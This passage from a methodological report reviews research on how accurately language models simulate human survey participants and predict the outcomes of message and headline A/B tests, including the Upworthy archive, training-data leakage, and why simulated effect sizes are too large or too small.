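Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, ran a more demanding test on a single topic, climate change. Their main data came from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 interventions or were in a control group. One intervention described the scientific consensus, and another asked people to think about their future selves. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a measure of environmental action, all converted to a 0–100 scale.

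They gave the profiles of the real participants to three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate one person for each participant. The public forecasting demo on the website of Hewitt and Ashokkumar's project also uses GPT-4o-mini, instead of GPT-4, to save money.

Li and Ji compared two kinds of accuracy. The first, which they call "statistical realism", is how closely the simulated answers resemble real ones. They measured it mainly by the average gap between each simulated answer and the real person's answer, which anyone with survey data can check. The second is accuracy about treatment effects, which requires an experiment on people to check.

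| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two ordinary regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their error on treatment effects was twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human answers, as in Huang and Lee's vaccine study. Even so, an average error of 9 points would obscure most effects of real messages, including the campaign advertisements that Hewitt's team studied.

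The average combines outcomes that vary widely in how hard they are to predict. Both the regressions and the models made by far their largest errors when predicting action. Li and Ji also measured how far each predicted effect was from the real one, not how well the models ranked the messages. The finding is therefore strong evidence against using these models to estimate how much a campaign will achieve, but weaker evidence against using them to choose between drafts.

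Adjusting a prompt to match survey answers more closely can make its predictions of experimental effects worse. An agency without experimental results would naturally adjust its prompt until the simulated control group matched an existing survey. Li and Ji imitated this by using the 5,093 people in the real control group to select two new prompting methods. One, few-shot prompting, added the answers of several similar people to each prompt. It matched individual answers most closely in all three models, but made the predicted effects worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

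The other prompt asked the model to reason from a psychological theory in which values shape beliefs and beliefs shape a sense of obligation to act. It improved the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, still higher than the error of the regressions. But it had mixed effects on how well the model matched individual answers, so an agency that chose prompts by that measure could easily have rejected it. Across all the set-ups, larger improvements in matching individual answers tended to go with worse predictions of effects (rank correlation −0.52).

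The two kinds of error were also nearly unrelated across countries, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Sampling error would have weakened any relationship, because each country averaged only about 80 people per condition, which leaves the human effects uncertain by several points. Still, Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, one on resisting climate disinformation (5,948 people in 12 countries) and one on the scientific consensus (14,837 people in 27 countries).

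One part of the study does suggest that the models' predictions respond to the content of the messages. Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions in several ways, including a simple paraphrase and a version that argued the opposite. Reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered its predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. Reversing a message about how many people were changing their habits lowered these predictions by 2.4 and 2.2 points. The predicted effects on action did not follow this pattern, and removing the persuasive force from the consensus message raised its predicted effect on action by 3.5 points. Belief and action were also much more closely correlated in the simulation than among the human participants (0.39 versus 0.11), and the correlation rose to 0.75 with the prompt based on psychological theory.

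### Counting replications

Other researchers have counted how many published findings a model reproduces, without measuring how well it predicts the size of the effects. In 2024, Leo Yeykelis and colleagues used simulated people to rerun published experiments on the effects of media messages. They reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions, for a total of 90 of 133 findings.

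A main effect is the overall difference a message makes. An interaction is a difference that depends on another factor, as when the pharmacist's signature persuades people in small towns but not in cities. An agency that wants to send different texts to different groups is assuming that such interactions exist.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, summarised in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). Across dozens of psychological experiments, GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of main effects and between 46% and 63% of interactions. Its responses often showed larger effects than those of the human participants, and they showed significant effects where the original studies had found none.

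That last result makes the percentages hard to interpret. Most published main effects are significant and in the direction that the researchers expected, so a model could reproduce most of them by assuming that every hypothesis is correct. Correctly predicting null results would be better evidence for the model, but GPT-4 sometimes predicted effects where people showed none. This is a serious fault in a pretest, because the agency can't identify the drafts that have no effect if the simulated audience responds to all of them.

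*LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity on a mathematics task and a social judgment task. All three reproduced the direction of the human effects and the original pattern of statistical significance. Their effect sizes varied, with Gemini's consistently too high and Perplexity's closest to the human data. Two tasks are a limited test, though, and the direction of a well-chosen hypothesis is easy to guess.

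### Have the models read the answers?

A language model's training data includes many research articles. If GPT-4's training data included the results of the 70 experiments, the model could have recalled those results rather than predicted them, and its accuracy would be weak evidence of how well it would handle the agency's unpublished drafts. Memorisation wouldn't make its forecasts for those drafts any worse, but the agency would have decided to trust them because of a misleading track record.

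Lehr (2024) gives the objection some support. In tests as a research assistant, ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

The Nature study was designed with this problem in mind. Many studies in its archive came out after GPT-4's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Correlations remained high for studies not yet published or publicly posted by then. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, compared with 0.85 for the whole archive. If the model had been relying on memory, it should have done worse on the unpublished studies.

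This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just reproducing results from its training data. It doesn't rule out some contribution from memorisation, because the unpublished experiments may have had effects that were easier to predict, or a wider spread of effects, which alone raises a correlation. It also conflicts with Lehr's result less than it seems to, because a new experiment on a familiar subject, such as attitudes to immigration, may closely resemble dozens in the model's training data, whereas highly novel data may resemble nothing in it. Anthis, a researcher whose views appear in a Stanford University article (2025), also notes that models generalise poorly to new settings. Predictions should therefore be more reliable for the agency's reminders about a familiar vaccine than for a first message about an unfamiliar disease.

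Studies outside message testing suggest how much memory can inflate a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the Hubble models, some of which had known amounts of test material deliberately mixed into their training data. Measured accuracy always rose with the amount of test material included. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answered forecasting questions about real events, and their accuracy was up to 0.26 higher on questions from before their training cutoff. Large commercial models outperformed smaller, locally run models by 35.8% across all questions, but by only 8.9% on questions whose answers couldn't have been in their training data.

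Checking for unusually confident answers won't always reveal the leak. On the older questions, Google's Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities, as we would expect if they had learned the outcomes in training. Anthropic's models were also more accurate on those questions, by a similar margin, but they were no more confident.

Newer models make this harder to rule out because their training data is more recent. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* lists a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5, and 31 January 2026 for the Chinese model MiniMax-M3. An experiment published in mid-2025 is therefore a clean test for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.5. Hewitt and Ashokkumar announced their working paper in August 2024, so even GPT-5's training data could mention it. An archive that was safe for testing GPT-4 can't be assumed safe for its successors. A model with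 web search has the same problem whatever its cutoff, since it can look up any result that is online.

GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3.5 at this task, and the models of late 2026 may be better still. But developers train models mainly to be more capable in general, and predicting an ordinary audience is a different skill. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) examines how general capability relates to this skill in 35 models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study uses base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, because that training tends to make simulated opinions too uniform. An agency that uses an ordinary chatbot is using a model that has had this training.

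A new model is best tested on experiments whose results never left the organisation that ran them, because it cannot have learned those results in training. A health agency could rerun its old message tests on the model and compare the rankings. It would need quite a few tests, because a single one may give too imprecise an estimate. If ten messages from one test gave a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and measured effects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the model's predictions could be anywhere from worthless to excellent.

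## How well models predict clicks and other behaviour

Most experiments in the *Nature* study's main archive measured what people thought or intended, but a publisher wants to know what readers will do. Readers can click on a headline they say they dislike. One website's old headline tests have become the standard way to check whether a model can predict clicks.

### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy, a US website, repackaged stories and videos from elsewhere online for readers who mostly arrived through social media. For each article, its writers drafted several "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. The site showed each visitor one package at random and recorded whether they clicked. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published every test the site ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The archive contains 32,487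 A/B tests, 150,817 packages, 538 million impressions (times the site showed a package to a visitor) and 8.2 million clicks.

Anyone can download this archive, and few other sources offer so many randomised comparisons of real behaviour. Matias (2024) thinks it may still be the largest open archive of randomised trials in the social sciences. It leaves out the images but labels the packages that shared one, so researchers can pick out tests in which only the headline varied. Because it has no information about individual readers, researchers can use it to test whether a model predicts the average reader's choice, but not the choices of groups such as older readers or Republicans.

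Part of the archive is unreliable because, between June 2013 and January 2014, a service that cached pages to cope with heavy traffic probably showed everyone the same package for a while, then switched to the next. Readers of different packages therefore came at different times, so both the headline and the time of day may have affected clicks. The problem may affect 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. In December 2024, Matias and colleagues published a correction advising researchers to leave these tests out of causal analyses. Seven teams had already published such analyses. When they repeated their work without the doubtful tests, none of their findings changed materially.

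### Three ways to predict the winner

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, used 17,681 of the tests, averaging 4.4 headlines each, to compare three approaches. The simplest was prompting OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to choose the catchiest headline, sometimes after showing it two or five solved examples. They also converted each headline into an embedding and trained an ordinary regression to predict clicks from it. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on the results of past tests.

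In the July 2024 draft of *LOLA*, the embeddings and the fine-tuned model were right 82–84% of the time. The published abstract describes the same two approaches as only "marginally" more accurate than random predictions. The results differ because the researchers changed the question between the July draft and the November 2024 revision, not because the models became worse.

| Method | July 2024: better of two headlines | November 2024: best of all headlines in a test |
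|---|---|---|
| Random guess, as reported | 50% | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 48.7–54.2% | 29.8–34.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 57.3–63.6% | 37.9–40.0% |
| OpenAI embeddings and a regression | 82.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 46.9% |

The July draft used only the 39,158 pairs of headlines, out of 140,655 possible pairs, whose click-through rates differed significantly. Ye and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that picking the wrong headline matters little to a publisher if the two do about equally well. But a publisher can't know in advance which pairs will differ. In the revision, the task was instead to pick the single best headline in each test, whether or not the differences were significant, and most tests had at least four headlines.

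A later study confirms that changing the question is enough to explain the drop. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained a different 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way and scored it on both tasks. It picked the better headline in 82.7% of pairs with a clear difference, but the best headline in 43.4% of full tests.

"Marginally" may also be too harsh. Based on Ye and colleagues' count of headlines per test, a random pick would be right about 25% of the time, not 33%, and Jung and An report a chance level of 25.1% for their sample. Measured against 25%, the fine-tuned model found the best headline nearly twice as often as chance.

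The weak results for prompting hold in both versions. Solved examples helped GPT-4 a little, but examples that named the wrong winner helped about as much as correct ones, so the model was probably learning the format of the task rather than what readers liked. People did no better. Their 4,571 answers on pairs with significantly different click-through rates were about as accurate as random guesses.

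### Why even a perfect predictor would miss

One of the tests that Ye and colleagues reproduce compared three headlines about fracking in New York. The headline that mentioned Yoko Ono got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, a click rate of 1.24%. One offering readers a way to help got 19 clicks from 2,639 (0.72%), and one about the state's water supply got 15 from 2,675 (0.56%). The first headline's click rate was over 70% higher than the second's, but two equally good headlines would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The order of the other two could easily be due to chance.

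The standard error of a click-through rate measures how far the recorded rate typically falls from the true one. For a true rate p and n impressions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose headline A has a true click rate of 1.5% and headline B one of 1.3%, and each gets 3,600 impressions, about the average in these tests. The standard errors are 0.20 points for A and 0.19 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.28 points, which is larger than the true gap of 0.2 points. A will therefore come out ahead in only about 76% of such tests, and a predictor that always picked the better headline would be scored as correct only that often. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting this gap reliably would take about 55,000 impressions per headline, 15 times as many.

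Keeping only the significant results raises the same perfect predictor's score from 76% to 97%. The measured gap must be at least 0.54 points to count as significant, which happens in about 11% of these tests, and A is ahead in 97% of those. The measured gap in those tests is also at least 2.7 times the true gap, which is the winner's curse again.

Adding headlines makes the task harder. If A is tested against three headlines that all have a true rate of 1.3%, it gets the highest recorded rate only about 57% of the time. In tests like this one, the fine-tuned model's 46.9% would be closer to the ceiling of 57% than to the 25% expected by chance.

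The gaps in real tests vary in size, but the archive's figures allow a rough estimate of the ceiling on accuracy. About 28% of all pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. If the true gaps are normally distributed and all tests are equally precise, the standard deviation of the true gaps is about 1.5 times the standard error. The correlation r between true and measured gaps is then 0.83. By the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π, a perfect predictor would match the recorded winner in about 81% of all pairs. These assumptions seem reasonable because they also imply that 15% of pairs would differ significantly at the 1% level, close to the actual 17%.

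The result also depends on the page, the timing and the reader. Upworthy sometimes placed the package at the bottom of a page, where many visitors never saw it. If half of A's and B's visitors had not scrolled far enough to see it, both click rates and the gap between them would have halved, but the standard error would have fallen by only about 30%. The perfect predictor's score would therefore have dropped from 76% to about 69%.

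Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's admirers could temporarily make up most of the participants in any test then running. Random assignment keeps such a test fair, but the winning headline is the best one for those readers. The editors could also stop a test whenever they judged they had seen enough, and they did not calculate in advance how many impressions it would need.

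### Headline predictions by newer models

Models newer than GPT-4 do better. Jung and An, of the company Sigmine, left out the months with faulty randomisation, trained models on tests from before October 2014 and tested them on later ones. From each later test with a significant difference, they took the pair of headlines that differed most clearly, for a total of 2,892 pairs. They asked Anthropic's Claude models which headline got the higher click-through rate. They also used a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, that they had not trained on the headline tests, and asked it which headline it would click on.

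| Model | Use | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Asked | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Asked | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Asked | 72.1% |
| Embeddings and a regression | Trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on clicks | 86.5–87.4% |

The figures for Haiku and Sonnet come from 2,292 of the pairs. The range for the trained Qwen3-8B covers the two best training methods, which did about equally well.

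Training on clicks mattered far more than model size. Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on clicks, has 600 million parameters, yet it beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. More elaborate prompting improved accuracy only slightly. On a sample of 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 scored 70.2% with a single answer and 73.7% when it reasoned at length and the researchers took the majority of five answers. Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% on the full set after reading the ten most similar solved pairs.

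These scores come from the easiest pairs, like those in the July draft by Ye and colleagues. The two versions of the trained Qwen3-8B picked the best headline in only 46–47% of full tests. Jung and An did not run the Claude models on that task.

Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 predicted clicks more accurately when asked for a direct forecast than when asked to answer as a reader. Asking Sonnet 5.5 which headline it would click on, instead of which one got the higher rate, lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 65.5%. Haiku 5.5 fell from 61.4% to 51.1%, barely better than chance. Jung and An also cite a study by Maiorano in which a panel of ten simulated personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single prompt about a generic reader did. A more elaborate panel did not reduce accuracy but brought no clear gain. It combined eight personas with solved examples and learned from past clicks how much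 weight to give each persona. With Sonnet 5.5 it scored 71.0% on the 600 pairs, about the same as Opus 5.5 without personas.

Swapping the order of the two headlines changed Sonnet 5.5's choice in 28% of pairs and Haiku 5.5's in 33%. A publisher should therefore ask the model about each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as no prediction.

Some of the errors are systematic. Upworthy headlines with a question mark tended to lose to versions without one (the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17). Qwen3-8B predicted the opposite (+0.08) before it was trained on clicks, but came close to the real pattern afterwards. Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction but underestimated the effect (−0.07). In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) studied 417 Upworthy tests that compared a question with another kind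 of headline, and found that the raw predictions recovered 39% of the real effect.

In one pair of headlines, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%, while an alternative that named the superhero as Batman and ended with a question got 0.27%. Opus 5.5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B both chose the Batman version, while the trained model chose the one with the higher rate.

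The models could have remembered some winning headlines, because the archive is public and Upworthy published the winners on its site. Jung and An gave Qwen3-8B, before training it on clicks, the first half of 600 headlines, and it completed one of them exactly. It was no more likely to recall winners than losers. They did not run this check on the Claude models. If those models did remember some winners, training on clicks gives a larger advantage than the difference in scores.

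### Learning from a publisher's past tests

A publisher needs a lot of past tests to train such a model. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 86.5% to 84.5% when Jung and An used half of their training data, and to 77.8% when they used a quarter, about 1,900 sets of headlines. Few organisations have run that many tests, and the health agency with its ten drafts has not.

An organisation without its own archive of past tests might train a model on someone else's. *Experimentation Accelerator* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Adobe product that ranks draft marketing texts by expected click-through rate. Legal restrictions prevented the team from training it on customers' data, so they used Upworthy's headlines. The program turns each text into an embedding, reduces the embedding to fewer dimensions and predicts the click-through rate by regression. During training, each Upworthy test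 had its own baseline, so the appeal of an article was not counted as an effect of its headline.

The team then tested it on 65 experiments by Adobe's customers. It picked the best version in 70% of them, compared with 43% for random guessing, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual order averaged 0.51. This is encouraging because the customers were selling products to a different audience about a decade later. But all 65 experiments had produced a significant difference, which makes the winner easier to predict, as in the July draft of *LOLA*. The compression step worked best when the team based it on the texts of the test experiments. If they judged this by the results of the same 65 experiments, the 70% is somewhat optimistic.

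A model trained on clicks can also learn shallow lessons, which become obvious when it writes headlines instead of ranking them. In *Why it Works*, a Yale working paper, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) tried to teach a model why headlines succeed. An abstract of the work, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that standard fine-tuning on test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also increased exaggeration and narrowed the vocabulary. The model presumably learned to overuse "shocking" because the word appeared in enough winning headlines.

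The Yale team's method adds a set of hypotheses to the training. The researchers give a language model small batches of winning and losing headlines, and it generates possible reasons for the difference, such as that a headline withholds information or puts a person at the centre of the story. They keep a hypothesis only if it improves the generated headlines across the whole training set, then search for the combination that works best. During fine-tuning, they give the model this combination along with the examples, which steers it towards headlines that fit the hypotheses.

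The study drew on 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines in 38% of comparisons and those from standard fine-tuning in 31.5%. The new method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration, although the researchers had not trained the model to avoid either. The gains were largest when training data was scarce, which would suit a small publisher. But the evaluators stated preferences rather than clicking, and a click model is supposed to improve on stated preferences. A live test of the generated headlines would be more convincing.

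### Web pages, videos and field experiments

Before clicking on a headline, a reader sees mostly its text. Other behaviour depends on more than the text, and models often predict it less well. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 real A/B tests of web pages and asked it to predict which version had won. Its agreement with the real results was 0.141 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each version wins half of the time, the model was right 57% of the time. On the tests with statistically significant results, Dooskin could not rule out that the model was guessing. The model did better when it was confident, so the company recommends acting on its confident predictions and ignoring the rest.

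Jung and An found that information about the reader can improve click predictions more than training does. Using records from a news service, they asked models which of several articles a particular reader had clicked on. A random guess would be right 22% of the time. Sonnet 5.5 scored 28.7% without information about the reader and 38.1% with a list of what the person had read before. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the service's clicks improved by about as much with the same list, and the two models scored almost the same on a larger sample.

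Neither model was good at predicting how long people would watch a short video. Both were better at predicting which videos would get more likes per view, and training improved these predictions. On 200 new videos, with text taken from the video frames as well as the title, the trained model was right 78% of the time and Sonnet 5.5 58% of the time. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the headline tests because they come from ordinary usage records. A video may have got its likes because its creator was popular or because the recommendation algorithm promoted it.

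The most optimistic figure comes from a study of field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings. For *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 276 of them from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, school incentives and health insurance. Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and its conclusions, 1,261 in all. For each conclusion, it also wrote a version with the opposite direction and usually one that stated no relationship. OpenAI's models then read the design and chose among the statements. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it first had to list the factors that would decide the answer, and 75% without that step. A random guess among three statements would be right 33% of the time.

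The task is much easier than choosing a message. Chen and colleagues tested only the direction of effects, and they removed the numbers from conclusions that stated a size. Direction alone would not show which of the eight CVS texts worked best. As with the counts of replications, a model could also score well by assuming that the researchers' hypotheses were correct.

GPT-4o did best on papers published in 2024, although its training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it was not relying on memory. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because economists often circulate working papers years before a journal publishes them, so the training data may include many of the 2024 results in an earlier form.

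The errors were also very consistent. When the researchers asked each question 20 times, the model was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%. The topic and tone of a conclusion explained only a few per cent of the variation in accuracy, so knowing them would rarely help identify which predictions to distrust. If an agency asked 20 times whether a pharmacist's signature would raise vaccination and got the same answer each time, that answer could still be wrong.

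## Why simulated effects come out the wrong size

When GPT-4 simulated the survey experiments in the *Nature* study, it produced effects about twice as large as the real ones. When GPT-4o-mini predicted click rates for Upworthy headlines, it put the effect of phrasing a headline as a question at only 39% of its real size. An agency therefore can't correct a simulated effect simply by halving it. Even within one study, the climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated, GPT-4o-mini overestimated how far messages changed people's beliefs but underestimated how far a message about people's future selves changed their actions.

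The Upworthy figure covers one feature of headlines on one website, while the *Nature* figure summarises hundreds of effects. Overestimates are probably the more common error, at least in survey experiments. Researchers have proposed several causes, some with much stronger evidence than others.

### Simulated people are too alike

A standardised effect is the difference between the average answers divided by their standard deviation, so an error in either can make it wrong. Suppose a message raises people's average answer on a five-point scale by 0.1, and the simulation predicts exactly that increase. If the human answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standardised effect is 0.1/1.2, or 0.08. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the simulated effect is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which is three times too large.

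Significance tests go wrong in the same way. With 400 respondents in each group, the difference of 0.1 is only 1.2 standard errors for humans, which chance could easily produce, but 3.5 standard errors for simulated people.

Researchers noticed this lack of spread early. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-3.5 answer as participants in a large US election survey and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The overall averages were close to the human ones, but the results were badly off when the team used the simulated answers to plan a study of political hostility. In the human data, the gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party had grown by 7.8 points since 2012 (standard deviation 31.4). In the simulation, it had grown by 12.5 points (standard deviation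 16.1). The change was 1.6 times too large and the spread was about half what it should have been, so the standardised change was three times too large. To have a 99% chance of detecting the change, a study would need 33 people based on the simulated figures and about 300 based on the human ones.

The problem persisted after GPT-3.5. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* also cites a 2026 finding that models answer "too consistently", and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a finding of low variance on the World Values Survey and a bias that varies by topic. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found severe uniformity in simulated survey answers and suggest that models favour the most common answer. If 45% of people like the 58-year-old Ohioan would choose 4 on a five-point scale, a model that always gives the most likely answer for him will choose 4 every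 time, and the simulation will omit the answers of the other 55%.

This hypothesis could explain both overestimates and underestimates. Suppose 48% of people who fit a certain profile would agree to get vaccinated without seeing a message, and 52% would after reading it. A model that always gives the most common answer would move from 0% agreement to 100%, turning an effect of 4 percentage points into one of 100. If the message instead raises agreement from 30% to 40%, the most common answer is still no, so the model predicts no effect. Real models are not usually this extreme, but GPT-5.4-mini came close in Huang and Lee's test, where all its simulated respondents agreed that vaccines are safe.

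The low variance is well established, but it can't fully explain the wrong effect sizes, because some of the errors are in the averages. Li and Ji measured effects in points on a 100-point scale, without dividing by the spread, and the models still missed by about 9 points.

### Effects where people show none

Besides exaggerating real effects, models can predict effects where people show none. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, looked for both errors in scenario experiments, in which people read about an invented situation and answer questions. They drew the experiments at random from five leading psychology and management journals, excluding studies a model could not take part in, such as those that measured heart rate or relied on group interaction.

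The final version of the study, published in 2025, covers 156 experiments. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, these models also produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where the human experiments had found none.

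In the 2024 version, which tested only GPT-4 on 154 experiments, a significant simulated effect was weak evidence of an effect in people. GPT-4 produced a significant result for 86.5% of all main effects, and for 71.6% of those that were not significant in people. These figures imply a rate of about 91% for the effects that were significant in people. If half of the agency's drafts work, a significant simulated result raises the probability that a given draft works from 50% to only 56%.

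Some of these apparent false positives may be real effects that the human experiments were too small to detect, as Cui and colleagues note, but this is unlikely to explain all of them. The simulated samples were 1.5 times as large as the human ones. Even if every null result concealed a real effect that the original experiment had a 50% chance of detecting, repeating the experiments with 1.5 times as many people would produce a significant result only about 67% of the time, which is below GPT-4's 71.6%.

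GPT-4's effects, measured as correlations, were on average 1.43 times as large as the published ones. Its 95% confidence interval contained the human effect in only 19% of cases. Even a perfect simulation would reach only about 78%, because the human results also contain sampling error. The human effect was below the interval in 52% of cases and above it in 29%, so GPT-4 underestimated a substantial minority of effects even though its effects were too large on average.

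The published effects may themselves be too large. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project that retested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences with new or independent data. About half of the findings held up, and their effects were often weaker than in the original papers. If the same is true of the scenario experiments, GPT-4 exaggerated the true effects by more than a factor of 1.43, and some of the results counted as its successes would not hold up in a new sample of people.

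Cui's team also found that GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones in 97% of cases, and took this as a sign that the model's answers varied too little. This is weak evidence, because the width of a confidence interval for a correlation depends mainly on the number of respondents. A sample 1.5 times as large would make the interval about 18% narrower even if the simulated people varied as much as real ones.

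### Reactions to wording

Some false positives probably occur because models respond to differences in wording that people ignore. *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence of this from survey questions. Models can also mispredict the effect of edits that do matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and the models' answers diverged from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

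In a simulated pretest, only the message differs between two prompts, so anything in it that shifts the model's probabilities, such as its length, its tone or a pharmacist's name, appears as an effect of the message. A real person glancing at a vaccine text on a phone may notice only the topic. This may explain the inflated effects in message experiments, but that is an inference, because the evidence on wording comes mostly from survey questions.

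The agency can check its own simulation by entering a close paraphrase of one draft as if it were a competing draft. People would presumably respond to the two versions almost identically. If the simulated audience rates them 3 points apart, a 3-point lead for any other draft is little evidence that people would prefer it.

On sensitive subjects, simulated effects can be too small. In the 2024 version of Cui's study, GPT-4 was less likely to reproduce effects involving race, ethnicity or ethics than other effects, and the ratio of its effect sizes to the human ones was also lower on these subjects. Ning Li, the team's leader, quoted by Tsinghua University, attributes this to the developers' safeguards. The models tended to choose the ethically safe answer even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. If every simulated person condemns discrimination in the strongest terms available,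 changing the details of the scenario can't change their answers.

### Distracted readers

Another explanation is that participants in online surveys skim. If a message moves those who read it by 2 points, but half of the participants don't take it in, the average effect is 1 point, while a model that processes every word might predict 2.

Ning Li offers a similar possible explanation for his team's results. He suggests that people's minds wander, while a model stays essentially the same each time a researcher calls it, so differences between groups come out larger and differences within groups smaller. His team's experiments did not test this explanation.

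Inattention among the human participants probably doesn't explain very much. Half of the participants in the *Nature* study would have had to ignore what they read for inattention alone to produce the doubling. Inattention also can't create an effect where attentive readers would show none, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4 underestimated 29% of the effects in Cui's study or why models disagree about the same experiment. In *LLMs in the Lab*, Gemini consistently exaggerated the effects while Perplexity came close to them, although both were compared with the same human participants. A direct test would be to give people an attention check before the message, then compare the simulated effects with the effects among those who passed.

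Even if inattention turns out to be important, the agency should plan around the diluted effect, because patients will skim the text message too.

Prompting the model to expect smaller effects may improve some predictions and worsen others. Li and Ji told GPT-4o-mini that behaviour typically changes less and more slowly than attitudes. The error in the predicted effect on action fell by 2.1 points for the message about the scientific consensus and hardly changed for the one about other people's habits. It rose by 8.1 points for the message about people's future selves, whose effect the model had already underestimated.

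### Why more simulated respondents don't help

An agency that distrusts a simulated effect may be tempted to run the simulation again with ten times as many profiles. The result of any such run is

simulated effect = real effect + model's bias + chance

and a larger sample reduces only the last term. With n simulated people per group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/n), which approaches zero as n grows. The bias stays the same.

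Suppose a message has no effect on people, but the model's bias raises its average answer by 0.05 on a five-point scale. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, typical results would be as follows.

| Simulated people per group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |

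Only the smallest run leads to the right conclusion, that the message may have no effect. The confidence interval shows how much the result would change if the agency ran the same model again, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from people. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis of the problem, concludes that simulated subjects can replace human ones outright only if they reproduce human behaviour without error. Running more prompts cannot establish that a model meets this condition.

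Using several models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites a test of six survey simulators by Zerhoudi, which found that agreement between models can hide errors they share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ and a variance of v, the average of m models has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging even an unlimited number of models would leave 60% of a single model's error variance, so the typical error would shrink by less than a quarter.

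Zerhoudi also found that shared errors cancel when they affect two groups equally, which is why subtracting the control average helps in a message pretest. The shared errors that remain are about the messages themselves, as when all the models overestimate how persuasive a pharmacist's signature is.

### Noise from single answers

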